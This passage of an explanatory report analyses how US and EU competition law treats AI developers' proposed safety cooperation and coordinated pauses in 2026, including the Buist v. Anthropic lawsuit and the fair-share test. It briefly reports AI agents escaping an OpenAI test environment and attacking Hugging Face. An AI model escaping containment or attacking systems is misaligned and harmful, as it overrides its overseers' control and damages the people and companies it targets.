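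American courts leave it to Congress to exempt agreements that benefit the public, so judges do not have to measure safety or decide what it is worth. The main drawback is that a useful agreement has to wait for Congress to act. This approach also favours industries that are good at lobbying. Farmers, insurers and newspaper owners have exemptions, but it is not obvious that their agreements do the public the most good.

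### Was the carmakers' investigation political?

In July 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen accepted California's terms on car emissions, which were stricter than the federal government's proposed standards. The Justice Department opened a preliminary antitrust investigation on 22 August, a day after President Trump attacked the deal on Twitter. The investigation became public in September, and critics called it a "nakedly political use of Justice Department resources", as DW reported.

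John Elias, an Antitrust Division lawyer, complained to the department's inspector general. Elias (2020), in *Testimony of John W. Elias*, told Congress that the enforcement staff doubted the legal and factual basis of the case and asked for more time, but that the division's leaders went ahead. By November each carmaker had sworn that it had made its own agreement with California and none with its rivals. The leaders then had staff examine California's plan to buy state vehicles only from companies that met its standards, although the state bought fewer than 2,700 vehicles a year. They closed the case in February 2020.

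The department had some grounds for looking into the deal. In a letter to a senator, the U.S. Department of Justice (2020) pointed out that the announcement had a single signature block for all four companies and used the words "we all agree". It also argued that a state's involvement does not in itself excuse collusion, quoting a 1940 Supreme Court judgment which warned that national policy would otherwise be made by "virtual volunteers" instead of Congress.

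*Preliminary Review of Allegations Concerning the Antitrust Division’s Handling* (2024), published four years later by the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, shows that officials first discussed the deal on 30 July and had a draft memorandum by 6 August, two weeks before the tweets. The lawyer who supervised the draft said nobody had told him what to conclude. He thought competitors may not agree to eliminate competition even if this reduces pollution, a view close to the Supreme Court's in the engineers' case. But on 22 August he had less than two hours to turn what he considered a preliminary sketch into the document that opened the investigation.

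Meanwhile, an official in the department's environment division had written to antitrust colleagues about "thinking creatively" to counter certain states and car companies. A senior antitrust official found a later email from him so offensive that he complained the same day. The environment official declined to be interviewed, and the inspector general could not compel him.

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found too little evidence of improper political influence to justify a wider review. According to Nieves (2024), in *DOJ says Trump-era probe of Calif. auto emissions deal wasn’t political*, the inspector general also said that the investigation "gave us pause". The headline overstates the finding, which does not rule out such influence.

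The case is therefore weak evidence that politicians directed an antitrust investigation, but good evidence that some officials wanted to use one against a policy they disliked. It also shows that a narrow legal test does not prevent political influence, because officials still choose which agreements to investigate. A public-benefit test would give them more discretion. The federal government thought stricter standards would make cars too expensive, while California wanted the cleaner air. An authority free to weigh car prices against air quality might have reached different conclusions under different presidents.

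### Dividing the task

This power could be limited by letting another public body certify the benefit, so that the competition authority judges only the restriction. An environmental agency might certify that the cleaner detergent prevents €3,000 of damage to the river each week. The competition authority would then check whether the makers needed an agreement and whether they had included an unnecessary price clause.

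In 2015 an agency could truthfully have certified that the Dutch chicken plan would give birds better lives, but this would not have shown that the plan was needed, and supermarkets later went further without it. It is therefore safer for the agency to certify the harm each kilogram of pollution does, and for the competition authority to estimate how many kilograms the agreement would prevent. The firms also have to know which agency to ask. The carmakers could easily have obtained a certificate from California's air regulator, but the federal government would almost certainly not have accepted it.

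A certificate also leaves open whether buyers should pay €2,000 for a €3,000 gain to the river. The agency has established the gain, and the competition authority has established that the restriction is necessary. If the authority may not also weigh the gain against what buyers pay, even a tiny benefit could justify a large price rise, as it could under the agricultural exemption.

The legislature could settle this by setting the weights itself. An agreement would then pass if

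Σ wᵢaᵢ ≥ H

where aᵢ is the amount of pollutant i that the agreement prevents, wᵢ is the value that parliament puts on each unit of it, and H is the harm to buyers. Suppose each of the 1,000 bottles of detergent sold each week releases 100 grams of a pollutant, and parliament values each kilogram at €30. The agreement prevents 100 kilograms a week, worth €3,000, and passes because the harm is €2,000. At €15 a kilogram it would fail. Voters could argue about the €30, and firms would know it before they signed anything.

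However, a parliament that can agree on €30 a kilogram can usually tax the pollutant at the same rate. The tax would add €3 to the cost of a bottle made with the old ingredient, while the cleaner ingredient adds only €2, so each maker would switch without an agreement. Fixed weights are more useful where the damage is hard to tax, for instance when European companies buy cotton from regions that are short of water. They help little with benefits such as animal welfare, which have no obvious unit to price.

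Bellis would prefer to extend the agricultural exemption's approach to other industries, since he sees no reason to reserve it for farmers. But outside agriculture, the EU's legislature lacks the special powers it used to drop the fair-share test. It could perhaps specify how to measure a fair share, but abolishing the condition would require a Treaty change. Galli and Santoni suggest coordinated guidance from the EU's competition authorities, with binding rules where appropriate. Guidance could make judgments in Lisbon and Vienna more consistent, but officials would still choose the values it reflects.

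## How does competition law treat safety agreements between AI developers?

In the engineers' case, the US Supreme Court rejected the defence that competition in a dangerous trade harms the public. Several advanced AI developers now make much the same argument about their own industry. In September 2026, the head of one of them called for developers to slow down together. Rivals endorsed the idea the same day, and four of their customers sued within a week.

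### What Amodei asked for

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. By then, AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors. In July, according to the law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 AI agents had escaped from a test environment at OpenAI, and hundreds of them had attacked Hugging Face, another AI company.

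The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

A company can take the first step alone, and Anthropic promised to do so. The second step is harder because it requires competitors to agree. Holland & Knight describe possible checkpoints. For example, a model that can break into computers at a certain success rate would have to pass set safety tests before its developer could continue. Developers might also limit the computing power they use for training, or how far they let AI systems improve other AI systems.

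Amodei acknowledged that some of this was "legally challenging" and would need government support. He wanted the US government to mediate, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. A waiver covering only conversations would let developers discuss whether a model is too dangerous to release, but it might not let them agree to withhold it.

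Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry should slow down but was less worried about the law. Two days later he wrote that "we do not believe we need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. He was referring to starting the work and did not claim that every later agreement would be lawful. By October, AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. This exemption would go much further than a waiver for conversations.

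### From shared warnings to a shared pause

Much safety cooperation carries little risk under the Sherman Act. If one developer discovers a trick that makes its model explain how to build a weapon, it can warn the others without telling them its prices or launch dates. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the two US federal antitrust agencies, said in 2014 that sharing technical data on cyber threats was unlikely to raise concerns if firms designed the sharing properly. Lawyers writing on Mondaq think the same reasoning can cover incident reports and information about misuse and vulnerabilities in AI models.

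The antitrust risk grows when companies learn about each other's plans. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025 but used only models already on the market, and suspects that fear of antitrust scrutiny may have been why. Testing an unreleased model would catch dangers earlier, but it would also show a rival what the model can do and perhaps how soon it will launch.

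A common standard for safety tests falls somewhere in between. It can leave each developer free to decide when to launch, but it can also delay everyone's products or shut out small developers that cannot afford the tests.

Most of the legal difficulty concerns a coordinated pause, an agreement between AI developers to stop or slow the training or release of more capable models. In the best-known design, from Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing*, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. They all resume once they have investigated the danger and met predefined safety thresholds.

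Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that the antitrust risk of a pause depends on what binds the developers to each other. If each decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little risk under Section 1 of the Sherman Act. If they contract with each other to stop, a court could treat the contract as a bare agreement to limit output, which is illegal per se. In an intermediate version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and orders the pauses. This is easier to defend, but one developer's failed test still keeps another's product off the market.

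| What developers do | Main concern for competition | Risk in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Share vulnerabilities and incident reports | Slight, if they leave out commercial plans | Low |
| Test each other's unreleased models | Rivals learn about capabilities and launch dates | Depends on safeguards |
| Write common safety standards | Standards may delay products or exclude small firms | Depends on what the standards require |
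| Pause independently | None, without an agreement | Low |
| Let a common auditor order pauses | One firm's failure stops another's product | High |
| Agree with each other to pause | All of them delay their products | Highest, possibly illegal per se |

The features that make a pause work also make it easy to prosecute. A developer is unlikely to stop unless it knows that its rivals have stopped too, so an effective pause needs firm commitments, notification, inspections and consequences for cheating. Felstead points out that a court would treat these as evidence of an agreement and its terms. The soap makers needed an outside auditor because they too had to know that their rivals were complying. In the EU they could at least argue that the auditor was indispensable, but this would not help them under the per se rule.

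The wording and structure of an agreement can make it easier to defend. Holland & Knight contrast a promise to slow development together with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second carries much less legal risk because the companies still compete on when to launch. A short pause might also be defensible as part of genuine joint research. Suppose three developers find the same dangerous behaviour in their models and stop related training for two weeks while their researchers look for the cause together. Their lawyers could argue that the pause merely supports the research, so the rule of reason applies. That argument would be much weaker for a general agreement not to release better models for a year.

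Even under the rule of reason, the developers might not be able to rely on safety, because *Professional Engineers* rejected the argument that competition could be restrained to protect public safety. Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient with AI, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who have bought nothing from the developers. But the developers would need to persuade judges that AI is fundamentally different from other dangerous products.

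OpenAI's charter promises a kind of pause. If another careful developer comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with that developer and start assisting it. Felstead observes that a company can stop competing on its own, but presumably cannot assist a rival without the rival's consent. OpenAI might therefore make an unlawful agreement if it kept this promise, though the conditions are so vague that it may never have to keep it.

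### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's company, which makes the Grok models) in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The plaintiffs in the case, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, pay for at least one of the companies' AI services and want to represent all paying subscribers in the US. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that they allege the four companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly. They are asking for a jury trial, an injunction and treble damages (three times the loss they can prove).

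The plaintiffs allege that subscribers will get less for their money. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month, and a better model would be worth an extra $5 a month to her. If the companies' agreement delays that model by six months, she loses $30 and could recover three times that, or $90. With 10 million such subscribers, the companies would owe $900 million. The plaintiffs would have to prove that the model would have come out earlier without the agreement, which is difficult if the developer had its own reasons to wait.

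Stan describes a complaint based almost entirely on public statements, with no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as the acceptance. Tom's Hardware reports that they trace the coordination to July, when leading developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The plaintiffs also use Amodei's request for a waiver to argue that the companies knew the risk and went ahead anyway. He did not receive one, and Altman said OpenAI would not wait. The day after Altman's post, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

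This is fairly good evidence that the companies were talking to each other, but weaker evidence that they agreed to slow down. Altman's statement, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", could be a commitment or simply an opinion about what the industry should do. US courts require facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just similar behaviour by rivals. Lehane's remark may be more useful to the plaintiffs than the essay because it concerns private work between competitors, and the plaintiffs could request the records of that work if the case goes forward.

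Later events may not help the plaintiffs much either. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company needed the time to protect the model against theft and improve its behaviour, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). A company may lawfully delay training on its own. If all four had announced six-week delays in the same month, the plaintiffs would have had a stronger case, though still not proof.

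The plaintiffs accept that AI development should slow down and do not claim that the safety concerns are false. They argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", and that each company should answer for its own products. Their position is consistent, but they do not address the first-mover disadvantage a company faces if it slows down alone. An injunction would not speed up development, because each company could still choose to wait.

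The complaint is the latest reported step in the case. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) still described it as a new lawsuit on 8 November.

### Why the officials object to an exemption

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, responded to the companies' request on 15 September by saying that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". In business, a moat is whatever keeps competitors out. Safety rules can keep them out because, like the audit fee for the soap label, they burden small companies most. An exemption would also let the large developers stop competing with each other.

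The companies' commercial position gives this suspicion some support. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, thinks many of their safety concerns are sincere, but also that the companies are vulnerable to cheaper rivals, especially developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites an estimate by Mozilla that such models were only a little over four months behind the leading closed American ones in September. If the four companies stopped for six months while everyone else continued at the same pace, they would fall behind. A private pause would therefore work poorly as a cartel unless new rules also slowed their rivals. This makes the combination Ferguson described more worrying than an exemption alone.

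In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, published in the *Washington Monthly*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse". They still want safety talks, and propose a structure for them until the federal government provides real leadership.

The Justice Department was more welcoming. Stanley Woodward, who was running its Antitrust Division, thought existing law could allow cooperation on safety and said that any leading developer with a concern "would get a meeting". He cited the 2014 statement on cyber threats, and the department was reportedly considering new guidance. Woodward's position was temporary, as President Trump had in July nominated Adam Candeub to lead the division.

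Two former heads of the agencies also opposed an exemption, according to Mondaq. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC, said existing laws already cover dangerous and defective products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division, argued that genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption because antitrust law does not prohibit it.

Officials appointed by presidents of both parties therefore agree, but mostly about the easy cases. Kanter is right that developers can warn each other about vulnerabilities, but no official promised in these remarks that developers may jointly stop training. A developer's lawyer would learn little from Woodward's offer until someone at the meeting described a specific pause and asked whether the department would challenge it.

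### What the experts would change

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts about safety cooperation between AI developers. Its *AI & Antitrust: The Bounds of Safety Cooperation* (17 November 2026) reports that most opposed a formal exemption but thought agency guidance would be useful. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another suggested that a standard-setting organisation could deal with safety under existing law. At least one was willing to accept an exemption. The answers are anonymous and the Chamber gives no count, so they are more useful for their arguments than as a measure of expert opinion.

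One respondent objected to letting the agencies weigh safety against competition at all, because *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids it and the agencies lack the expertise. This objection is awkward for the majority because, if safety does not count under the rule of reason, "existing principles" can clear cooperation that barely affects competition but cannot justify a pause that significantly affects it.

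Several legal changes are under discussion:

| Option | Would it cover a coordinated pause? | Would it stop private lawsuits? |
|---|---|---|
| No change | No | No |
| New agency guidance | It could explain when the rule of reason might apply | No, though courts may find it persuasive |
| Business review letter | Only if the Justice Department accepts the particular plan | No |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | No, unless Congress amends it | No, but it limits damages |
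| Exemption for AI security cooperation | Doubtful, if it covers only security | Yes, for the cooperation it covers |
| A law that requires developers to pause | Yes | Largely |

Guidance would be the quickest to issue. In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had described some kinds as unlikely to cause harm. Ferguson voted against the withdrawal, so his dislike of exemptions may not extend to guidance. In the first half of 2026 the agencies opened a joint public inquiry into replacing the guidelines, and several submissions asked for protection for safety cooperation. The main weakness of guidance is that it does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs such as the four subscribers.

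A business review letter, which medical suppliers used during the pandemic, has the same weakness. It would give the companies more certainty about a particular plan, but they would first have to agree on that plan in enough detail to submit it. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the existing routes allow more coordination than the debate about a waiver suggests. That is probably true of shared testing and research.

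The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research more firmly. Courts must judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason, and successful plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses. The subscribers in the earlier example would recover $300 million instead of $900 million. But the act does not protect agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests that Congress could allow such restrictions when they respond to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered capability, and are temporary, transparent and open to review.

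Congress could also exempt cooperation on AI security, as a bill from Senator Adam Schiff would do. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is a precedent. Under it, companies do not violate antitrust law by exchanging cyber threat indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes. Such an exemption would protect a developer that warns its rivals about an attack, but not necessarily the rivals if they responded by agreeing to delay their products.

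None of these measures would bind the European Commission, which could still apply Article 101 to the four companies.

### From a waiver to a law

Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a statute that obliges developers to stop at specified danger thresholds, because companies that obey a binding law are not conspiring. Amodei moved in this direction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, he asked Congress for:

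- risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally;
- independent safety tests, with a government power to block unsafe models;
- evaluators embedded in the companies;
- a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help to develop its successors;
- safety thresholds that developers must meet before they go further.

If four developers agreed among themselves to a 90-day waiting period, a court might condemn the agreement without considering its purpose. Developers who waited because Congress ordered it would be complying with the law. A law would also cover companies that refuse to join an agreement, and Amodei argues that one company backing away from its voluntary promises is enough to endanger the public. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait on its own, which is lawful but much shorter.

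A law would not answer the charge that the plan protects large companies from competition. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would create rules that large companies can afford to follow but start-ups cannot. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports safety advocates' reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially when users can download them and remove their safeguards. Congress could exempt small developers, but it would then need to decide how capable their models may become.

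Eleven weeks after the first essay, Congress had passed no new law. The companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, promising to police themselves. The government's involvement would not in itself excuse an agreement between them, just as California's involvement did not excuse the carmakers' agreement. In *United States*, Tam mentions several bipartisan bills that would require audits, incident reports or a way to shut down dangerous systems. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. These proposals may have a better chance in January because Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, but the new majority's AI policy was not yet clear.

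Meanwhile, the developers may lobby for such a law together, since American antitrust law generally allows competitors to petition the government jointly. They would still need to be careful what else they discuss, because the carmakers' recycling cartel grew out of lawful joint lobbying.

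## Could the fair-share test tell an AI safety agreement from a cartel?

In the US, AI developers may not be able to defend a pause by arguing that it makes people safer. In the EU they can make that argument, because safety can count as a benefit under Article 101(3). Hua and Belfield note that the Commission cleared a joint venture between the glassmakers Asahi and Saint-Gobain in 1994, partly because its new car glass would make driving safer. AI developers would still have to prove that their agreement makes people safer and that enough of the benefit goes to the people who use their products.

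### Fourteen ways to cooperate

Shin-Shin Hua, a competition lawyer, and Haydn Belfield, who researches catastrophic risks, examined fourteen proposals for cooperation between AI developers. For each, Hua and Belfield asked what it would achieve, how it might restrict competition and how developers could reduce the legal risk. They did not ask whether competition law makes AI safer or more dangerous overall. They cite no EU ruling on an AI safety agreement and reason mostly from cases about other industries. The Commission's two guidance letters of July 2025 concern patent licences and port vehicles, so they do not address AI safety agreements either.

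The table gives their main findings.

| Proposal | Main risk | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect a rival's systems | The inspector learns the rival's technology and plans | Use an independent body |
| Compare how much computing power each developer uses | Computing is a large part of a developer's costs | Use an independent body |
| Warn rivals before a release | The warning may lead to an agreement to delay | Send the model to a standards body with published criteria |
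| Lend researchers to a rival | They may pass on more than the project needs | Keep them away from sales and marketing staff |
| Pay outsiders who report flaws | Low, unless the outsider is a competitor | Share only what explains the flaw |
| Set voluntary standards | The standard may shut out some firms | Let everyone take part and use the result |
| Forbid publication of dangerous research | Possibly a restriction by object | Publish a redacted version, or share it with a trusted group |
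| Promise to give away enormous profits | Firms may limit sales to avoid paying | Count only profits above a threshold |
| Promise to stop competing with a rival and help it | Competition between them ends | Decide alone, and move staff to safety research |

Safety information is often especially sensitive because it is secret, recent and specific to one company. A year-old test result would reveal little about a rival's plans, but it would also be of little use for checking a model due out next month.

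Mutual inspections could pass the first condition of Article 101(3), because they should make AI safer. They would probably fail the indispensability condition, since a research institute could carry them out instead. But the institute must not pass secrets between the companies. Hua and Belfield cite AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy that the EU courts held liable for helping to run a chemicals cartel, although it sold no chemicals.

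They are more optimistic about standards. The Partnership on AI, whose members include AI companies, charities and universities, published voluntary recommendations that anyone could use. Their main criticism of the partnership is that outsiders could not easily see how it reached its decisions or what it did with public comments.

### The promise to assist a rival

The last row of the table is the "assist clause" in OpenAI's charter. A company that makes such a promise alone has not made an agreement with anyone. But if its rivals publish matching promises, an authority may treat the announcements as a common understanding, according to Hua and Belfield. They cite an investigation of container shipping companies in which the Commission took the preliminary view that publicly announcing future price increases could break the law. The same reasoning might apply to the public replies to Amodei's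 essay in September 2026.

If OpenAI then helped a rival, the two companies would need an exemption for their joint work. The block exemption for joint research would probably not apply, because it excludes agreements that limit output, and a leading developer may exceed the exemption's 25% market share limit. They would therefore have to prove all four conditions themselves.

One of the two difficulties Hua and Belfield expect is evidence. The companies would have to show that racing makes AI less safe, whereas competition law usually assumes that rivalry improves products. Hua and Belfield suggest that companies could instead rely on ordinary cost savings, which are easier to measure. But those savings have little to do with the reason for the agreement, and an authority could ask why two companies must stop competing in order to share costs.

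The other difficulty is that the law requires some competition to remain. If many strong developers stay outside the agreement, it is more likely to be lawful but does less to slow the race. Hua and Belfield recommend slowing the race while leaving enough competitors in it, but they cannot say how many would satisfy the law without undermining safety.

### What the 2023 guidelines changed

Hua and Belfield used the Commission's 2011 guidelines, which had no chapter on sustainability. Under the 2023 guidelines, developers can also count what users would pay to protect other people and users' share of a benefit to the wider public. The soft safe harbour could cover a common safety standard. Developers can also ask for a guidance letter, since an AI safety agreement would almost certainly raise a new question.

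The European Commission does not list AI safety among its sustainability objectives, but it defines those objectives broadly, and preventing a model from helping someone make a biological weapon seems to fit. Making a chatbot better at arithmetic is an ordinary improvement in product quality, which can still count as a benefit under Article 101(3) but would not bring an agreement within the safe harbour for sustainability standards.

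The changes help a coordinated pause less, because a pause limits output and so does not count as a sustainability standard. The Commission might still examine the pause's effects if its main object were safety, but not if firms used that aim to disguise a limit on output or innovation. A pause openly limits both, so its defenders would have to argue that there is no disguise. That argument might persuade the Commission, but probably not the Court, which treated the Irish beef processors' motives as irrelevant.

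### Three agreements and four conditions

Developers might share vulnerability reports, agree on minimum safety testing before release, or agree to pause work on models above a certain capability. The table shows how each would probably fare.

| | Vulnerability reports | Minimum testing | Coordinated pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Little or none, without commercial plans | Some models cost more or come out later | Nobody trains or releases a model above the threshold |
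| Benefit and evidence | Faster repairs; records of blocked attacks | Fewer dangerous models; faults found before release | A lower risk of catastrophe; test results and expert forecasts |
| Indispensability | Likely, because a developer cannot fix a flaw it does not know about | Likely for tests stricter than the law, if developers would otherwise skip them | Possible, if milder controls are not enough |
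| Fair share | Users get most of the protection | Likely, if testing costs little per user | Depends on a very small change in probability |
| Remaining competition | Almost all of it | Price, quality and launch dates | Existing models and prices; easier to accept for a short pause |
| Likely result | No exemption needed | Often no exemption needed | Probably a restriction by object, with a doubtful exemption |

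Vulnerability reports are the easiest to defend. Suppose a flaw lets attackers use AI assistants to steal €200 each from 50,000 people, or €10 million in total. A developer that receives a warning can repair its assistant in two days instead of thirty, and its records will show how many attacks it then blocked. The repair protects the developer's own users, and nobody has to pay more.

The reports can still reveal too much. When a flaw is in an unreleased model, rivals learn from the report that the model exists and perhaps what it can do, so the developer should leave out its name and launch date. Publishing the report would carry the least risk under competition law, but it would also alert attackers to the flaw before anyone had repaired it. A closed channel is therefore reasonable for a few weeks, provided every developer with an affected model can join.

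### When a safety test becomes a pause

Suppose five developers with 80% of the market agree to test their models for dangerous capabilities and not to release any model that fails. They exceed the soft safe harbour's 20% limit, so to qualify they must show that the standard does not significantly raise prices or reduce quality. If the tests cost €10 million and a developer has 50 million users, the cost is 20 cents per user. For a developer with 100,000 users it is €100, so a flat fee could shut small companies out. The safe harbour's conditions do not mention delay, so it is unclear how an authority would treat tests that take two weeks.

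If the safety tests restrict competition appreciably, the developers have to show why they need an agreement. They could argue that a developer that spends two weeks testing risks losing customers to a rival that launches in the meantime. But where the EU's AI Act already requires a test, that argument would work only if the agreement set a substantially stricter standard or let developers comply more quickly or cheaply.

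The safe harbour also requires developers that agree on a safety standard to leave outsiders free to sell models that meet only the legal requirements. In a soap agreement, this freedom does little harm, because a maker that keeps the dirty ingredient pollutes only in proportion to its own sales. With AI, one untested model from a small developer might cause the whole catastrophe the standard is meant to prevent, so leaving outsiders free could remove much of the standard's benefit.

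If three of the five developers can meet the pass mark and the other two can improve their models to meet it, the standard works like a ban on an unsafe ingredient. If nobody knows how to make a model pass, all five have to wait, and the standard has become a pause. An authority should therefore ask what a developer would have to do to pass, and whether any developer has done it.

### Why would developers need to pause together?

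A developer that stops alone may lose its place to a rival. Felstead gives the example of a 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks from technology, asked all developers to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer stopped. Felstead thinks this was because none could be confident that the others would follow. This is plausible, though some may have thought a pause unnecessary.

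Anthropic has since said it expects it would slow down or stop if other leading developers verifiably did the same. This is better evidence of a first-mover disadvantage, but a company can easily say this while expecting its rivals to refuse.

The developers would also have to rule out milder measures. Hua and Belfield mention more monitoring or auditing as a possible alternative to joint work under the assist clause. Developers could also release a dangerous model only to selected customers, but this would not prevent harm before release, as when agents escaped from an OpenAI test environment in July 2026. For that danger, an authority would have to compare a pause with better containment.

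Whether enough competition would remain depends on how long the pause lasts. Developers could still compete on price and on products built with existing models. A short pause might qualify as a temporary loss of competition. But in the European Commission's example, competitors hold back an old product while they introduce a better one. AI developers would instead be holding back the new one.

### How much must a pause reduce the risk?

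Let D be what the delay costs users, L the total loss from a catastrophe, u the share of that loss that would fall on users, and Δp the amount by which the pause reduces the catastrophe's probability. Leaving out other benefits and discounting, the pause passes the fair-share test if

Δp × u × L ≥ D, or Δp ≥ D / (uL)

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose a six-month pause costs 500 million users €20 each, or €10 billion in total, because they have to wait for better models. A catastrophe would cost €5 trillion, and half of this would fall on users. The pause must then reduce the probability of a catastrophe by at least

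€10 billion / €2,500 billion = 0.004

or 0.4 percentage points. If the whole loss would fall on users, 0.2 points would be enough.

| Reduction in probability | Gain to everyone | Result if users bear half the loss | Result if users bear all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | €5 billion | Fails: users gain €2.5 billion | Fails: users gain €5 billion |
| 0.3 points | €15 billion | Fails: users gain €7.5 billion | Passes: users gain €15 billion |
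| 0.5 points | €25 billion | Passes: users gain €12.5 billion | Passes: users gain €25 billion |

Nobody can measure such a small change. Suppose the risk is 1% without the pause and 0.6% with it. If the same six months could be repeated 1,000 times each way, there would be about ten catastrophes without the pause and six with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In reality, the six months happen only once. If no catastrophe follows, the pause may have prevented one, but most likely there would not have been one anyway.

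The washing machine agreement would still pass if the average buyer saved only half as much as expected, so it did not need such a precise estimate. With the pause, two experts could in good faith estimate reductions of 0.1 and 0.5 points, and the outcome of the case would depend on which estimate was accepted.

It is uncertain even whether a slowdown would make people safer. Felstead quotes Anthropic's warning that it could leave everyone less safe if the least cautious developers used it to catch up. And if developers resume without having made their models safer, they have only postponed the danger, so the only benefit they could count is the delay.

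### Can a small chance of a large benefit be enough?

The standard of proof creates a further problem, because a pause can be worth more than it costs on average and still probably achieve nothing. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the pause achieves nothing and a 10% chance that it reduces the risk by ten percentage points. The average reduction is one point. Users bear half the loss, so this reduction is worth €25 billion to them, well above the €10 billion cost.

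Hua and Belfield cite the Court's judgment in *GlaxoSmithKline* (2009), under which the Commission may have to decide whether an agreement is more likely than not to bring appreciable advantages. If developers must show that the pause will probably reduce the risk, they fail. They could reply that protection against a possible danger is itself an advantage, just as a seat belt is useful in a car that never crashes. This argument is reasonable, but developers have no evidence for a pause comparable to the thousands of crashes from which a seat belt's maker can show how well it works.

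Instead of calculating the probability, developers might rely on the other evidence the European Commission accepts when data are lacking. A public laboratory's finding that a model can design a dangerous virus would be strong evidence that the danger exists. It would be weaker evidence that six months without new models would reduce the danger, and it would not show that the reduction was worth €10 billion.

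A survey could ask users whether they would wait six months for better models in return for a lower risk. Their answers would help establish how much they would lose from the delay and how much they value other people's safety. But respondents cannot tell the authority whether the pause would work, and they may well give the same answer for a risk reduction of 0.2 points as for one of 0.4.

The size of the catastrophe matters as much as its probability. If the loss were €500 trillion instead of €5 trillion, a reduction of 0.004 points, or one in 25,000, would be enough. If the loss were large enough, almost any pause would pass the fair-share test, however long or badly designed. An authority could then learn little from the test and would have to rely on the other conditions.

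### Do users and beneficiaries overlap?

The share u depends partly on who counts as a consumer. A hospital that uses an AI model to read X-rays counts, and its patients might also count as indirect customers. If most people use AI in some form, consumers would largely overlap with the people a pause protects, as with washing machines, which most European households own.

The overlap between the developers' customers and the people a pause would protect also depends on the catastrophe. A cyberattack that cut off a country's electricity would harm nearly every AI user there. A biological weapon released in one city might harm only a few of the developers' customers, unless the disease spread. A developer cannot know beforehand which catastrophe a pause would prevent, so it has to estimate the overlap as well as the probability of a catastrophe.

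The overlap between consumers and beneficiaries cannot be complete if the danger extends to future generations. A child born in 2060 uses no AI model today, and her interests could enter the calculation only through her parents' willingness to pay for her safety.

### What the test would catch

The conditions would expose many ways to hide a cartel behind a pause, but mostly through the indispensability condition rather than the fair-share test. Suppose developers agree to pause and also to raise subscription prices by €1 a month, which costs 500 million users €3 billion over six months. Like the soap makers' price clause, the price rise would be unlawful even if the agreement as a whole left users better off.

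The same condition would rule out a promise not to hire each other's researchers, or a pause that also covered harmless models. It would also limit what developers learn about each other, because they need to know that their rivals have stopped, but not how much computing power each rival has or when it planned to launch. An auditor can inspect each developer's computers and tell the others only whether that developer has stopped.

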